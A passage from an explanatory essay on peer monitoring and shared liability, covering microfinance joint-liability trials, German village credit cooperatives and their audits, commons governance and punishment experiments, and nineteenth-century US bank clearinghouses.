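| Akhuwat, Pakistan | Added for all new loans | Loan terms stayed the same | About 40% less likely to miss a payment |

The randomised trials all found no difference, while studies of both lender-wide switches found an improvement. When a lender changes its liability rule everywhere, other improvements in its management can be mistaken for an effect of the new rule, although the staggered timing of the switches removes much of this risk.

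Meetings may also explain the pattern. Mahmud suggests that joint liability adds little where borrowers already have to meet, as at the Green Bank, but helps where they do not, as at Akhuwat. In Mongolia, joint liability added little even though neither kind of borrower had weekly repayment meetings. This may be because the individual borrowers had to pledge collateral, which may have improved their repayment as much as joint liability improved the groups'.

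The lenders also started with different repayment rates. Existing borrowers at the Green Bank missed only 7 or 8 per cent of their weekly payments, so joint liability had little room to improve repayment. At Saath, according to Mahmud, the rate of missed payments on first individual loans was 49 per cent. Carpena and colleagues argue that removing joint liability may not undo the habits of groups that are used to paying on time. That could explain the result in the existing Philippine centres but not in the new villages, where borrowers had no such habits.

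### Getting one borrower to watch

These trials inferred monitoring from what borrowers knew or how they repaid. In *Asymmetric group loan contracts*, Carli, Suetens and colleagues (2025) observed it directly in a laboratory game with students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. For 20 rounds, each member of a pair chose whether to pay to monitor the other. A monitored borrower had to choose the good project, while an unmonitored one could choose a worse project that brought a private benefit.

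When both borrowers had the same loan terms, monitoring was worthwhile for each only if the other monitored too. There were therefore two stable outcomes, one where both monitored and one where neither did. When one borrower had better repayment terms, that borrower did best by monitoring whatever the partner did, and the partner then did best by monitoring too.

| Loan terms | Partner | Both monitored | Neither monitored |
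|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | New each round | 3% | 66% |
| Equal | Same throughout | 8% | 80% |
| Unequal | New each round | 66% | 6% |
| Unequal | Same throughout | 56% | 29% |

Under equal terms, these players would have gained by monitoring if they had expected their partners to monitor too, so simple free-riding does not explain the failure. Keeping the same partner barely helped, even though repetition should make threats more credible. However, the relationships lasted only twenty rounds, and the players were students at computer terminals with little social collateral at stake.

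Unequal terms gave one borrower enough at stake to monitor alone, much like the large member in Olson's theory. Players' average earnings fell by only 0.4 euros from 7.6, while the lender's calculated profit went from negative to positive. But the game tested only the decision to monitor, because it assumed that monitoring always worked and that borrowers then chose their projects rationally.

*Reviving Joint Liability Contracts* (Carli, Cecchi and colleagues, 2026) tested joint liability with unequal terms among microfinance clients in urban Bolivia. Carli's (2024) registered plan called for 400 participants to play two games in pairs. In the first, players chose between a safe and a risky project. In the second, players whose projects succeeded could hide their success and refuse to repay. Under the unequal terms, a randomly chosen leader paid a lower interest rate if both projects succeeded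 in the first game, or if both players repaid in the second.

Unequal terms increased monitoring here too, but by much less. *Reviving Joint Liability Contracts* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, put the increase at 17 to 20 per cent, and a conference abstract by Carli, Cecchi and colleagues (2025) put it at 9 to 13 percentage points. Together, these figures imply that about half or more of the Bolivian players monitored even under equal terms, compared with roughly one in six of the Dutch students. The 2026 version reports that repayment also rose, particularly among borrowers who found joint liability acceptable.

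### When one default causes others

Besley and Coate predicted that a borrower who could repay one loan might default on it rather than pay for a partner too. A test came in India, where a Muslim organisation issued a fatwa that led Muslim borrowers to default on their microfinance loans. According to Giné and Karlan, people with loans through several groups tended to default in the groups with more Muslims, where they would have had to cover more of the debt. In 80 per cent of groups, but only 20 per cent of neighbourhoods, either everyone repaid or nobody did, which suggests that shared liability mattered more than general local pressure.

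Rigol, Roth and Tiara Torres (2025), in *Default Contagion in Group Lending*, measured this effect at one of Chile's largest microfinance lenders. They used unexpected deaths of borrowers, because a death stops someone's payments for reasons unrelated to how well the rest of the group is doing. They estimate that contagion, in which one borrower's failure to pay makes groupmates less likely to pay, causes more than two-thirds of default at this lender. (A death may also upset a group in other ways, which would exaggerate the estimate.)

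Rigol and Roth gave a lower figure in an earlier abstract, in the programme for the American Economic Association's *Finance and Development* session (2025). They estimated that each default caused another 0.8, so contagion accounted for 0.8 of every 1.8 defaults, or nearly half. By the same arithmetic, a share above two-thirds means that each initial default causes more than two others.

These estimates do not show whether joint liability raises default overall, because groupmates may also prevent some defaults by watching one another, or cover missed payments that would otherwise have become defaults. But contagion makes large groups riskier. If each member has an independent 5 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 23 per cent in a group of five and 40 per cent in a group of ten. In the model from *Group Survival Probability under Contagion in Microlending* (2025),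 adding members eventually leads the group to default if there is any contagion.

A lender can limit contagion by making members liable for only part of one another's debts. *Optimal (Partial) Group Liability in Microfinance Lending* (2012) finds that greater liability encourages members to help one another up to a point, beyond which they default deliberately. The Chilean lender instead began letting loan officers release a struggling borrower from joint liability without expelling them from the group, and Rigol and colleagues find that this reduced contagion.

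### Why lenders moved away

Several well-known lenders began moving away from joint liability before most of these results appeared. Under a new scheme called Grameen II, Grameen let defaulters renegotiate their loans without involving their groups. BancoSol in Bolivia converted much of its group lending to individual loans, and ASA in Bangladesh expanded quickly with individual liability.

de Quidt, Fetzer and Ghatak (2018), in *Commercialization and the decline of joint liability microcredit*, looked for a wider trend in data that lenders report to the organisation MIX Market. Among 583 lenders, the share of individual loans rose by about 5 percentage points between 2008 and 2014. This was a modest shift, and the data measure it imperfectly because some loans recorded as group loans may not have carried joint liability.

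One explanation for the retreat is the spread of profit-seeking lenders and growing competition. Suppose a loan costs the lender 105 and each borrower's project succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Borrowers with individual loans will repay up to 144 to keep their access to credit, so the lender can collect 115.2 on average. Under joint liability, a successful borrower must sometimes pay for two, so the lender has to charge less, say 115. A pair fails to repay only when both projects fail, so the lender is repaid 96 per cent of the time and collects 110.4 on average.

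A for-profit lender therefore prefers individual loans. A non-profit lender that only wants to cover its costs would have to charge 131.3 for an individual loan but 109.4 for a joint one. It chooses joint liability because borrowers pay less and are less likely to lose their credit.

Now suppose that other lenders arrive. Borrowers who default can borrow elsewhere, so they are willing to pay less to keep their present lender, and the most it can charge falls to 134 for individual loans and 108 for joint ones. Joint loans now bring in only 103.7, which does not cover the cost, so the non-profit lender has to switch to individual loans. For-profit lenders may instead switch to joint loans for groups with stronger ties. The most they can charge falls by 10 for individual loans but only 7 for joint ones, so joint loans can become the more profitable choice in those groups.

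The data support only part of this account. The share of individual loans was 10 to 20 percentage points lower at non-profit lenders than at for-profit ones. For-profit lenders also used joint liability more where competition seemed stronger, as the model predicts. But competition had almost no effect on non-profit lenders, so it does not explain why they would abandon joint liability. The measure of competition was also indirect, based on bank branches, cash machines and total domestic credit. The growing share of for-profit lenders remains a plausible cause of the retreat, and with experience, lenders may also have learned to judge borrowers without help from the borrowers' peers.

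### Meetings without liability

Many lenders that dropped joint liability, including ASA, kept their group meetings. Bandhan, an Indian lender with 3.6 million outstanding loans in 2011, made most of its loans through groups whose members were not liable for one another. Meetings save staff time because an officer can collect from many borrowers at once. They also make repayment public. In a model by Dhami, Arshad and al-Nowaihi, which they tested with borrowers in Pakistan, fear of shame encourages effort when people repay in public, and guilt towards partners encourages it under joint liability.

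Meetings may also help borrowers insure one another. De Quidt, Fetzer and Ghatak (2016), in *Group lending without joint liability*, cite an Indian trial in which groups with individual loans met more often, formed stronger ties and later repaid better. They argue that such ties can produce "implicit joint liability", in which borrowers help one another without the lender requiring it.

Voluntary help between friends can work better than a formal rule. In the earlier example, two borrowers each owed 100 and one had earned nothing. Joint liability led a partner with 700 to pay both debts, but it led a partner with 400 to default on both. Without joint liability, the partner with 700 may still pay both debts out of friendship, while the partner with 400 can repay their own loan and keep their access to credit.

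How well the informal arrangement works depends on how much members value their ties to one another. In simulations by de Quidt and colleagues, when those ties were worth 10 per cent of the loan, borrowers were 32.4 per cent worse off under the informal arrangement than under formal joint liability. When the ties were worth half the loan, borrowers were 5 per cent worse off under formal liability.

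## Village credit cooperatives and shared resources

More than a century before Grameen Bank, German villagers borrowed from cooperatives whose members were all liable for the debts. Friedrich Raiffeisen founded his first credit cooperative in the Prussian Rhineland in 1864. By the First World War, Germany had about 19,000 credit cooperatives, which had issued some 8 per cent of the country's banking liabilities, according to *Diversification, Liquidity, and Supervision for Small Financial Institutions* (Guinnane, 1995). Most were rural and resembled Raiffeisen's, though more of them belonged to a looser federation led by Wilhelm Haas than to Raiffeisen's own.

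A rural cooperative covered one village or a few hamlets and usually barred women. It took deposits from local people and lent the money out, often for ten years or more. Raiffeisen insisted on unlimited liability, which made each member answerable for the cooperative's debts with everything he owned. An elected management committee approved loans, an elected supervisory committee checked its decisions, and the whole membership met at least once a year. Usually only the treasurer drew a salary, and he was often the village schoolteacher.

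In April 1908, two brothers, both labourers, each asked a cooperative in the Rhineland for 100 marks, at least five weeks' wages. They had nothing to pledge, so each co-signed the other's loan. They paid 5 per cent interest, only slightly more than an established business would have paid its bank. Ghatak and Guinnane describe this case and mention another cooperative that gave a borrower extra time in 1892 because he and his son had been ill and potatoes had been expensive. The usual explanation for such lending, which Guinnane's *Cooperatives as Information Machines* (2001) sets out, is that neighbours know more about one another and can easily punish one another. Guinnane found in the surviving business records that cooperatives behaved as if they had both advantages.

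### A member with money at stake

Unlimited liability alone gives a villager little reason to watch any particular borrower. Suppose a borrower owes 100 and has a 70 per cent chance of being able to repay. Another member can raise that chance by watching, but each extra percentage point costs more than the last, so that 10 points cost 2.5 and 20 points cost 10. A member who would have to cover the whole debt would add 20 points, and one who would have to cover half would add 10. In 1908 the average rural cooperative had 94 members, so an equal share of the loss would be just over 1, which would lead a member to add only a fifth of a point.

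Cooperatives avoided this dilution by requiring a co-signer for most loans, which gave one person a large stake in each debt.

*Thy Neighbor's Keeper* (Banerjee, Besley and Guinnane, 1994) models how a cooperative can give its members a reason to monitor. A member who is not borrowing decides how hard to watch one who is. The cooperative can encourage this by making the watcher liable for the borrower's debt, or by having the watcher lend part of the money at a good return. Either incentive can be enough on its own. In the example, a member who lends 50 of the 100 at 10 per cent interest loses 55 if the borrower fails, and so adds 11 points, slightly more than a member who guarantees 50.

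German cooperatives fit this prediction. Almost all the rural ones had unlimited liability and did not pay dividends, while the urban ones mostly had limited liability and paid them. But urban cooperatives also employed more paid staff and averaged 469 members, who often did not know one another.

The dividends may also have had another purpose. Daripa (2008), in *Optimal collective contract without peer information or peer monitoring*, showed that a cooperative can improve its lending by paying members not to borrow. Suppose a project costs 100 and returns 200 if it succeeds. Half the members have good projects, which succeed 80 per cent of the time, and half have bad ones, which succeed only 40 per cent of the time and so lose money on average. If everyone borrows, the lender must charge 166.7 to break even. Members with good projects then expect to gain 26.7, and those with bad projects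 still borrow because they expect to gain 13.3 and have nothing to lose.

The cooperative could now pay 25 to each member who does not borrow and charge successful borrowers 156.25. Members with bad projects would take the 25, since borrowing would bring them only 17.5. Those with good projects would borrow and expect 35. Both groups would be better off, even though nobody would have monitored anyone or known whose project was good. The cooperative would still need some local knowledge to keep out people who would join only to collect the payment.

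In Daripa's theory, the payment is a high return on members' deposits, which from the outside looks just like a reward for monitoring. Daripa concluded that separating the two effects would take much more empirical work. His model assumes limited liability, so it casts doubt on the monitoring explanation for urban dividends but does not explain why rural cooperatives kept unlimited liability.

Unlimited liability also put the richest members most at risk, since creditors could collect more from them. By Olson's reasoning, they should have been the most willing to monitor, but they could also refuse to join. Haas generally favoured unlimited liability but accepted limited liability in regions such as the Prussian east, where wealth was so unequal that rich people might otherwise have stayed away.

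### Auditing the managers

Neighbours knew who drank and whose cow had died, but few could read a balance sheet. Guinnane (2001), in *El "amigo y consejero"*, lists three dangers in how cooperatives ran their business: fraud, bad bookkeeping and honest mistakes, such as keeping too little cash in reserve. Many village managers did not know how to do the job, whereas economic theory usually assumes that managers are competent but might abuse their position.

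The members did not reliably supervise them. Supervisory committees rarely overturned a decision, and auditors often had to tell the committees to hold meetings and keep minutes. In 1904, only 14 of the 83 members of the Limbach cooperative came to its general meeting. Attendance could be higher when something important was at stake, as in 1907, when 180 of 206 members came to a meeting in nearby Hüttersdorf.

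The cooperative law of 1889 required an outside audit at least every two years. Ordinary German joint-stock companies had no comparable duty until 1931, as Guinnane (2003) notes in *A “Friend and Advisor”*. The law partly confirmed existing practice, since the largest cooperative groups had reportedly required audits for membership in the early 1880s. Regional auditing associations, which the cooperatives joined voluntarily, sent an auditor for several days to check the books, correct the arithmetic and question the managers. The supervisory committee then had to present the auditor's report to the next general meeting. In East Prussia in 1910, a cooperative in Raiffeisen's group paid 20 marks a year plus 3 per cent of its profit, and 10 marks plus expenses for each day of the audit.

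An association could not force a cooperative to follow its advice, only expel it. Expulsion was a serious threat because a cooperative usually had to belong to the association to use the association's regional cooperative bank. The associations also had their own reason to be strict, because rival federations publicised one another's scandals, and an embezzlement in one village could frighten depositors in every cooperative of the same group. Guinnane compares this shared reputation to that of a fast-food chain, and the auditing to that of the New York Clearinghouse, an association of competing banks.

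Some audits had an effect. In 1899 an auditor told the members of the Maulburg cooperative that their late treasurer had taken about 1,275 marks. He reminded them that they shared the blame, because none of them had objected to the previous year's false accounts. Days later, the treasurer's widow and children agreed to repay the money. In Miel in 1909, an auditor found the books in order, but also found that the head of the supervisory committee had been dead for more than a year and nobody had replaced him.

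Most such stories come from the associations, which wanted to justify their fees. One German author claimed that cooperatives outside the associations went bankrupt more often, but Guinnane knew of no data to support this. Raiffeisen's group also fell short of its aim to audit every cooperative each year, reaching only about three-quarters of them even in a good year such as 1913.

### Why the model failed in Ireland

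Irish reformers copied the rural German cooperatives closely from 1894, and almost all of the copies failed. The organisers blamed "the natural kindliness of the people", which made them easy-going about debts. Timothy O'Herlihy, a former cooperative secretary, proposed that each cooperative cover a larger area, so that outsiders could take the blame for harsh decisions. Ghatak and Guinnane object that this would have lost the local knowledge the cooperatives depended on. German cooperatives could keep that knowledge and still have an outsider deliver bad news by sending for an auditor.

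Members also had little to lose, so kindliness cannot be the whole explanation. Irish cooperatives attracted few deposits and lent mostly government money. The government was unlikely to sue poor farmers for repayment, so members' unlimited liability meant little in practice. In Germany, by contrast, a default threatened the savings of people in the same village. Irish borrowers also had other sources of credit, which made exclusion less of a threat. Christopher Colvin and Eoin McLaughlin's 2014 study *Raiffeisenism Abroad*, which compared Ireland with the Netherlands, where the same model prospered, also stressed the competition that Irish cooperatives faced from established institutions.

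### Peers or an inspector

A lender can hire an inspector to monitor its borrowers or reward the borrowers for monitoring each other. Which option is cheaper depends largely on the inspector's and the borrowers' monitoring costs and on whether the borrowers collude.

In the earlier example based on Laffont and Rey's model, care cost a borrower 9 and raised the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.9. The lender had to give up 27 on average to obtain it. Now suppose monitoring costs 1 and prevents most of the shortcuts a careless borrower could take, so carelessness saves only 3 instead of 9. A reward of 10 for success is then enough to induce care, and it costs the lender 9 on average.

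If the lender cannot see whether an inspector has done the work, it can pay the inspector a bonus when the loan succeeds. An inspector who does nothing saves 1 but lowers the chance of the bonus by 0.3, so the bonus must be at least 3.33, which averages 3. The lender gives up 12 in total.

Two borrowers can do the same job for less by monitoring each other. If monitoring costs each of them 1, and the lender pays each 11.1 only if both succeed, the lender pays an average of 9 per borrower. A borrower who neglects to monitor saves 1 but loses 3 on average, because the partner stops taking care. The reward that makes borrowers careful therefore also makes them monitor each other. Conning identified this as the advantage of peer monitoring, since the lender does not have to pay for monitoring separately.

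The advantage disappears if the borrowers collude. Two partners who agree to leave each other alone and take no care can expect 13 each, compared with 8 if they do what the lender wants. To make care and monitoring worthwhile for the pair, the lender has to raise the reward to 22.2. (The resulting cost of 18 is higher than the 16.2 in the earlier example because there the partners could see each other's efforts for free.)

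| Who monitors | Average cost to the lender per borrower |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 27 |
| Inspector, if monitoring costs 1 | 12 |
| Inspector, if monitoring costs 2 | 15 |
| Partners who do not collude | 9 |
| Partners who collude | 18 |

In this example, honest partners are the cheapest monitors unless they would need an extra 3 or more to accept the risk. Each partner goes unpaid 19 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent under an inspector, because a careful borrower can lose the reward through a partner's bad luck. If the partners would collude, an honest inspector is cheaper as long as monitoring costs the inspector less than 3, which is three times a neighbour's cost. An inspector also has an advantage in larger groups, because the inspector's bonus does not shrink as more people share the loss.

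Much of an inspector's cost comes from motivating someone whose work is hard to observe. If the lender could verify the work, it could pay the inspector 1 instead of 3. In 1906, Raiffeisen's federation introduced "super-auditors", who repeated some audits to check the original auditor. Bribes can also be less tempting to an auditor who hopes for years of further work, because he has a reputation to lose.

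### Guards on common land and water

People who share a pasture or an irrigation canal all lose when somebody takes too much, although they do not guarantee one another's debts. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared groups that had managed such resources for a century or more with groups that had failed. In the groups that lasted, the monitors were users or people who answered to the users.

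The village of Törbel in Switzerland limited each family to as many cows on the common alpine pasture as it could feed through the winter. A local official fined those who sent more and kept half of each fine. Japanese villages that shared forests and meadows appointed guards or had the men take turns guarding, and the guards could demand cash and saké from anyone they caught. These rewards gave enforcers a private reason to do a job that benefited everyone.

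Around Valencia in Spain, farmers took turns drawing water from a canal. The next farmer in line was usually waiting at the canal and would notice at once if the one before took too long, so watching required almost no effort. The farmers also employed guards, who answered to officials the farmers elected.

The lasting groups usually punished a first offence lightly and increased the penalty for serious or repeated offences. In the Japanese villages, this could end in ostracism or even banishment. Ostrom argued that a small fine was often enough for someone who had broken a rule in an emergency. It reminded the offender of the rule and reassured everyone else that others were not getting away with cheating. A light penalty is also easier to impose on a neighbour, something that had proved difficult in Ireland.

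Ostrom's comparison cannot show how much any one rule contributed, because the successful groups shared several such features and the failed ones lacked several. Laboratory experiments can change one rule at a time.

### Paying to punish

In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, published in 1992, Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner had groups of eight students divide tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource. A group gained most if its members put a total of 36 tokens into the resource. If each player looked after only their own gain, the group would put in 64 and earn about 40 per cent of the possible gain. When players had plenty of tokens and could neither talk nor punish each other, they earned even less, 21 per cent.

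The researchers then let players pay a fee to fine one another. A selfish player would never pay it, but many did, and they mostly fined those who had overused the resource. The gain rose to 37 per cent, but subtracting the fees and fines cut it to 9 per cent, leaving the groups worse off than before. Groups that could talk and chose to set up their own system of fines kept 90 per cent. They rarely needed the fines because nearly everyone stuck to the agreement.

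In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter gave each member of a group of four 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a common project. Each token contributed paid 0.4 to every member, so it cost the giver 0.6 but made the group 0.6 richer. In some rounds, players could also pay to reduce one another's earnings. This option roughly tripled average contributions when the groups changed every round, and more than doubled them when the groups stayed the same. By the last round with this option, about four in five players in the stable groups contributed all 20 tokens.

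Group members can benefit from the punishment of free-riders without helping to pay for it. Suppose one player pays 5 tokens to punish a free-rider, who then contributes 10 more tokens in the next round. Each of the other three players gains 4 tokens, so the punisher has a net loss of 1, while the two who did nothing gain 4 each. Players in changing groups had even less to gain, since the benefit went to strangers, yet they still punished. Fehr and Gächter attribute this partly to anger at free-riders. A group that cannot rely on anger can pay for enforcement instead, as Törbel did with its share of the fines and the German cooperatives did with their auditing fees.

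Players sometimes punish the wrong people. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner saw some fines that looked like mistakes or blind revenge. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran a similar contribution game with students in 16 cities. In some cities, players punished generous contributors almost as heavily as free-riders, perhaps in revenge for punishment they had received earlier. When players could punish each other, average contributions ranged from about 6 tokens out of 20 in Athens to 18 in Boston. Where players often punished the generous, allowing punishment did little or nothing to raise contributions. The players in these games were anonymous, whereas a village guard who fined the wrong person had to face the other villagers.

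## Nineteenth-century bank clearinghouses in the United States

A German cooperative expelled from its auditing association lost the use of its regional bank. American clearinghouses, associations in which a city's banks exchanged cheques every day, could make a stronger version of this threat. New York's banks started the first clearinghouse in 1853, and by 1914 more than 200 cities had one, according to Jaremski (2017), in *The (Dis)Advantages of Clearinghouses Before the Fed*. The country had no central bank then, so clearinghouses also came to supply emergency credit when depositors panicked.

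### The daily exchange

A bank that accepts a cheque drawn on another bank has to collect the money. Before 1853, each New York bank did this by sending messengers to the others. At the clearinghouse, clerks exchanged all the cheques in about ten minutes, and each bank then paid in or took out only the difference between what it owed the others and what they owed it.

Settling net balances through the clearinghouse saved a great deal of cash, but it could leave a bank waiting for money from a bank it had never dealt with. Suppose Ash, Birch and Cedar are banks. Birch holds $300 of cheques drawn on Ash, and Cedar holds $300 of cheques drawn on Birch. Birch's two balances cancel out, so Ash pays $300 to Cedar. If Ash fails before paying, Cedar goes short because of a bank whose cheques it never accepted. The clearinghouse did not guarantee payment. In New York, banks that had exchanged cheques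 with the failed bank had to advance the missing cash, as Hoag (2016) explains in *Clearinghouse loan certificates as interbank loans in the United States, 1860–1913*. In this example, Birch would have to advance the $300.

People could also learn less about a bank from its cheques than from the private banknotes that cheques replaced. Dealers had bought riskier banks' notes at a discount, and newspapers had printed the discounts. Cheques had no such market, so the other members of the clearinghouse had more reason to judge a bank's soundness for themselves, as Gorton and Tallman (2016) argue in *How Did Pre-Fed Banking Panics End?*.

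New York's clearinghouse required each member to hold reserves of 25 per cent and to report its average loans, cash and deposits every week for publication. A committee of bankers could examine any member and demand securities to cover its daily balances. In Chicago and St. Louis, clearinghouse examiners arrived without notice and reported on bad debts and on money the bank's directors owed it. Gordon Smith, an assistant examiner for the Minneapolis clearinghouse, argued in 1908 that clearinghouse examiners had an advantage over government inspectors because they could tell when one firm was borrowing from several banks at once. Smith was praising his own profession, but the advantage is plausible, since each loan could look safe to the bank that made it.

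The committee did not publish everything it found. In November 1881, it examined the Tradesmen's National Bank after rumours about it, and told the newspapers that the bank was "entirely sound". The committee's minutes from five days later, which Gorton and Tallman quote, record weak assets and large loans to the bank's officers and against its own stock. The committee warned the officers that without reform "disaster must eventually and surely result".

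### The threat of exclusion

A clearinghouse member that ignored a warning could lose its place at the daily exchange. It would then have to collect its cheques bank by bank or persuade a member to clear them, and depositors would guess why it had left. Bolles, who described the system in 1903, thought that leaving under pressure was essentially the same as closing the bank. In May 1893, the National Bank of Deposit was losing depositors, and the Seaboard National Bank refused to go on clearing for it. The clearinghouse committee inspected the National Bank of Deposit for two hours that evening and recommended that it liquidate.

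Clearinghouse members also lost little by excluding a small bank and refusing its cheques, unlike players who imposed fines in the laboratory games. After excluding the bank, members no longer had to worry that it would fail to pay them.

The threat was weaker against a large bank whose collapse would hurt the rest. When the Metropolitan National Bank ran out of cash in the panic of 1884, about two-thirds of its deposits belonged to other banks. The committee had it examined at once, and one committee member offered examiners from his own bank. The clearinghouse then kept it open with emergency credit that reached $7.5 million, about as much as its deposits when the panic began. Members could attach conditions to such help. In 1907, the committee asked every director of the Mercantile National Bank to resign before it would extend aid.

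### Credit that every member guaranteed

The emergency credit usually came as clearinghouse loan certificates. Suppose that Ash again owes $300 at the daily exchange, but during a panic, and cannot spare the cash. It offers a loan committee of bankers assets worth at least $400, because the committee lends no more than 75 per cent of the assets' market value. If the committee approves, it gives Ash a certificate for $300. Ash hands this in instead of cash, and the clearinghouse manager passes it to Cedar, which has to accept it.

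Ash pays interest on the certificate, usually at 6 or 7 per cent a year, and Cedar receives it. Cedar can use the certificate to pay Birch the next day, and Birch then collects the interest. After the panic, Ash redeems the certificate and recovers its assets.

If Ash fails first, its assets may not cover the debt. Suppose they fetch only $240 and Ash has nothing else, leaving $60 unpaid. The surviving members share that loss in proportion to their capital and surplus, regardless of who holds the certificate. If Cedar is twice Birch's size by this measure, Cedar loses $40 and Birch loses $20.

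Members could not opt out of the arrangement. The New York clearinghouse suspended the Chemical National Bank for three months for refusing to accept certificates. In 1873, the members resolved to expel any bank that tried to improve its reputation by staying out of the arrangement.

The New Bagehot Project's *Broad-Based Emergency Liquidity* puts the peak amount of certificates outstanding in 1873 at $22.41 million. In 1907, the New York clearinghouse issued $101 million of certificates against assets worth $151.7 million. Its president said in 1908 that it had issued $260 million on nine occasions without a loss. This may reflect careful lending, but pledged assets also had to lose at least a quarter of their value before other members lost anything. Members therefore had more reason to check the assets than to monitor the rest of the borrower's business.

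The prospect of another panic encouraged members to look more closely at one another. In June 1884, just after that year's panic, they wrote the power to examine any member into their constitution. Later that month, a committee noted that a serious crisis "involuntarily compelled" every member to "make common cause" with the others, and concluded that members needed to ask whether all of them were conducting their business properly.

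### How far the guarantee went

Economists disagree about how much clearinghouse members guaranteed. Gary Gorton argued in a 1985 article that a panic turned a clearinghouse into something like a single firm. Hoag replies that there is no direct evidence that members guaranteed anything beyond the certificates, such as one another's deposits. If they guaranteed only the certificates, each member stood to lose much less from another bank's carelessness than Gorton's account implies.

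Hoag also argues that certificates worked much like loans between individual banks. In the example, Cedar goes without its $300 and earns the interest, while the clearinghouse lends nothing. Around a quarter of the banks that borrowed certificates in 1884 and 1893 were net lenders, because they held more certificates than they had borrowed. Unlike an ordinary lender, Cedar cannot refuse the loan or negotiate the rate. It also has no special reason to investigate Ash, because all the members would share the loss. The loan committee investigates Ash instead, so this is delegated monitoring by peers.

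In 1873, New York's banks pooled their cash so that a committee could move it from strong banks to weak ones. They did not repeat this in later panics. Hoag cites two explanations from the economist O. M. W. Sprague: safer banks felt they were subsidising others that had taken more risk and then expected help, and some banks accepted special deposits that escaped the committee's oversight.

### Keeping depositors in the dark

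The New York clearinghouse issued certificates in five panics between 1873 and 1907, and each time it temporarily stopped publishing individual banks' weekly figures. It published only the totals for all its members, and it usually kept the borrowers' names secret. Gorton and Tallman argue that depositors would otherwise have run on the weakest bank, then on the next weakest, and so on. Each run would have forced the members to guarantee more emergency credit.

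During panics, clearinghouses kept the condition of individual banks secret, so depositors could judge only the group as a whole. In the panics of 1873, 1893 and 1907, banks also restricted cash withdrawals. People who needed cash could buy it with certified cheques, but at the worst moments a dollar in cash cost about $1.05 in these cheques. This premium fell to zero before the banks resumed normal payments, which Gorton and Tallman take as a sign that depositors again trusted the banks as a group. In 1893 and 1907, imported gold was also refilling the banks' reserves, so secrecy was not the only reason for the recovery.

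Because of the secrecy, depositors had to rely on the committee's reports, and its members had an interest in making those reports favorable. In October 1907, the committee declared the New Amsterdam National Bank solvent, but the bank closed at the end of the following January. Grameen's borrowers also kept what they knew about one another from the lender. The bankers' silence, however, may have protected the depositors it misled, since a run could have ruined sound banks too.

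Secrecy was not always essential. In 1890, newspapers published the names of three banks that had borrowed certificates, along with the amounts. The state closed one of the three, but the panic did not spread and the other banks kept paying out cash.

### What kept members open

Gorton and Tallman count only five failures among members of the New York clearinghouse in the five panics. They leave out some doubtful cases, such as the National Bank of the Commonwealth, which went into receivership as the panic of 1873 began. The low number does not show that members monitored one another well, since emergency credit and limits on withdrawals also kept banks open.

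Records from 1873 help separate these causes. Anderson, Hachem and Zhang (2021), in *Reallocating Liquidity to Resolve a Crisis*, found that most certificates went to the banks under the greatest pressure at the daily exchange, which were also losing deposits much faster than the others. Both the banks that received certificates and those that did not came out of the panic with about as much cash relative to deposits as before. In their model of the panic, certificates achieved almost half of the possible improvement over ordinary lending between banks. But New York had too little cash for any reallocation to save every bank, and in the model it was the limits on withdrawals that prevented failures.

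The prospect of rescue can create moral hazard, but Anderson and colleagues cite Hoag's finding of no evidence that riskier banks borrowed more certificates in the panic of 1893. Having to pledge good assets may have held riskier banks back. The finding covers only borrowing during the panic, so some banks may still have taken more risk beforehand because they expected help.

### One bank with the whole loss at stake

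Most New England banks had earlier relied on a single monitor, the Suffolk Bank of Boston, which cleared their banknotes and lent to them from the 1820s to 1858. If one of these banks failed, Suffolk alone bore the loss on any of that bank's notes and debts Suffolk held. Clement (2010), in *The Suffolk System*, reports that in the 1850s these banks owed Suffolk about $1 million on average, roughly as much as Suffolk's own capital.

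The Suffolk Bank could not free-ride on anyone else's monitoring. Its president complained to a Vermont bank that the bank was relying on too many loans that might not be repaid on time. Suffolk could also tell a bank to pay off its debts and, if it did not, demand gold and silver coin for its notes. Of the 354 banks in the system, 24 (6.8 per cent) failed, compared with 14.5 per cent of banks in four other eastern states. The states differed in other ways, so Suffolk's monitoring may explain only part of the gap.

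Weber (2012), in *Clearing Arrangements in the United States before the Federal Reserve System*, found that the Suffolk system had fewer failures than the later clearinghouses but acted less like a lender of last resort. He attributes both differences to incentives. A bank that bears every loss gains the most from monitoring but takes the greatest risk by lending in a panic, whereas clearinghouse members could share that risk.

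Some observers thought that Boston's banks used the Suffolk system to exploit country banks. *The Efficiency of Self-Regulated Payments Systems* finds more support for a favourable view of the system, partly because New England's banks could issue more notes and those notes traded at low, uniform discounts.

### Banks and trust companies outside

Jaremski studied seven states between 1880 and 1910 and found that only 56 per cent of the banks in clearinghouse cities joined their local clearinghouse. Over that period, 35 per cent of members closed, compared with 55 per cent of non-members in the same cities.

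After allowing for differences between banks and between places, Jaremski estimates that the arrival of a clearinghouse reduced a member's chance of closing in a given year by about 1 percentage point and raised a non-member's by 3.2 points, though some of the closures may have been mergers. Changes in members' balance sheets reduced their risk by only a further 0.17 points. This gives limited support to Gorton and Donald Mullineaux, whose 1987 article emphasised examinations and monitoring as the way clearinghouses kept their members solvent. Members probably survived mainly because they could borrow in a panic and depositors knew it. But balance sheets do not record every precaution a bank takes, so monitoring may have reduced risk by more than 0.17 points.

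Non-member banks also began to keep more of their money at other banks. Jaremski suggests that they wrongly expected the clearinghouse to protect the whole city. In a panic, they could lose access to those deposits, and they could not borrow certificates.

The panic of 1907 exposed the same gap in New York. The city's trust companies competed with banks for deposits, but none belonged to the clearinghouse, partly because of its high reserve requirement. They also handled relatively few cheques, so exclusion from the daily exchange was a weak threat. On 21 October, the National Bank of Commerce asked the clearinghouse to help the Knickerbocker Trust Company. The clearinghouse refused, mainly because Knickerbocker was not a member. At about the same time, 25 of the clearinghouse's 53 members were contributing to a rescue fund for the Mercantile National Bank, which was a member.

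Depositors soon withdrew $13 million in a single day from another firm, the Trust Company of America. The banker J. P. Morgan, the Treasury and several large banks helped support the trust companies, and the runs subsided in early November after the trust companies committed $25 million of their own. The clearinghouse's own members had been issuing loan certificates since 26 October and were also restricting cash payments.

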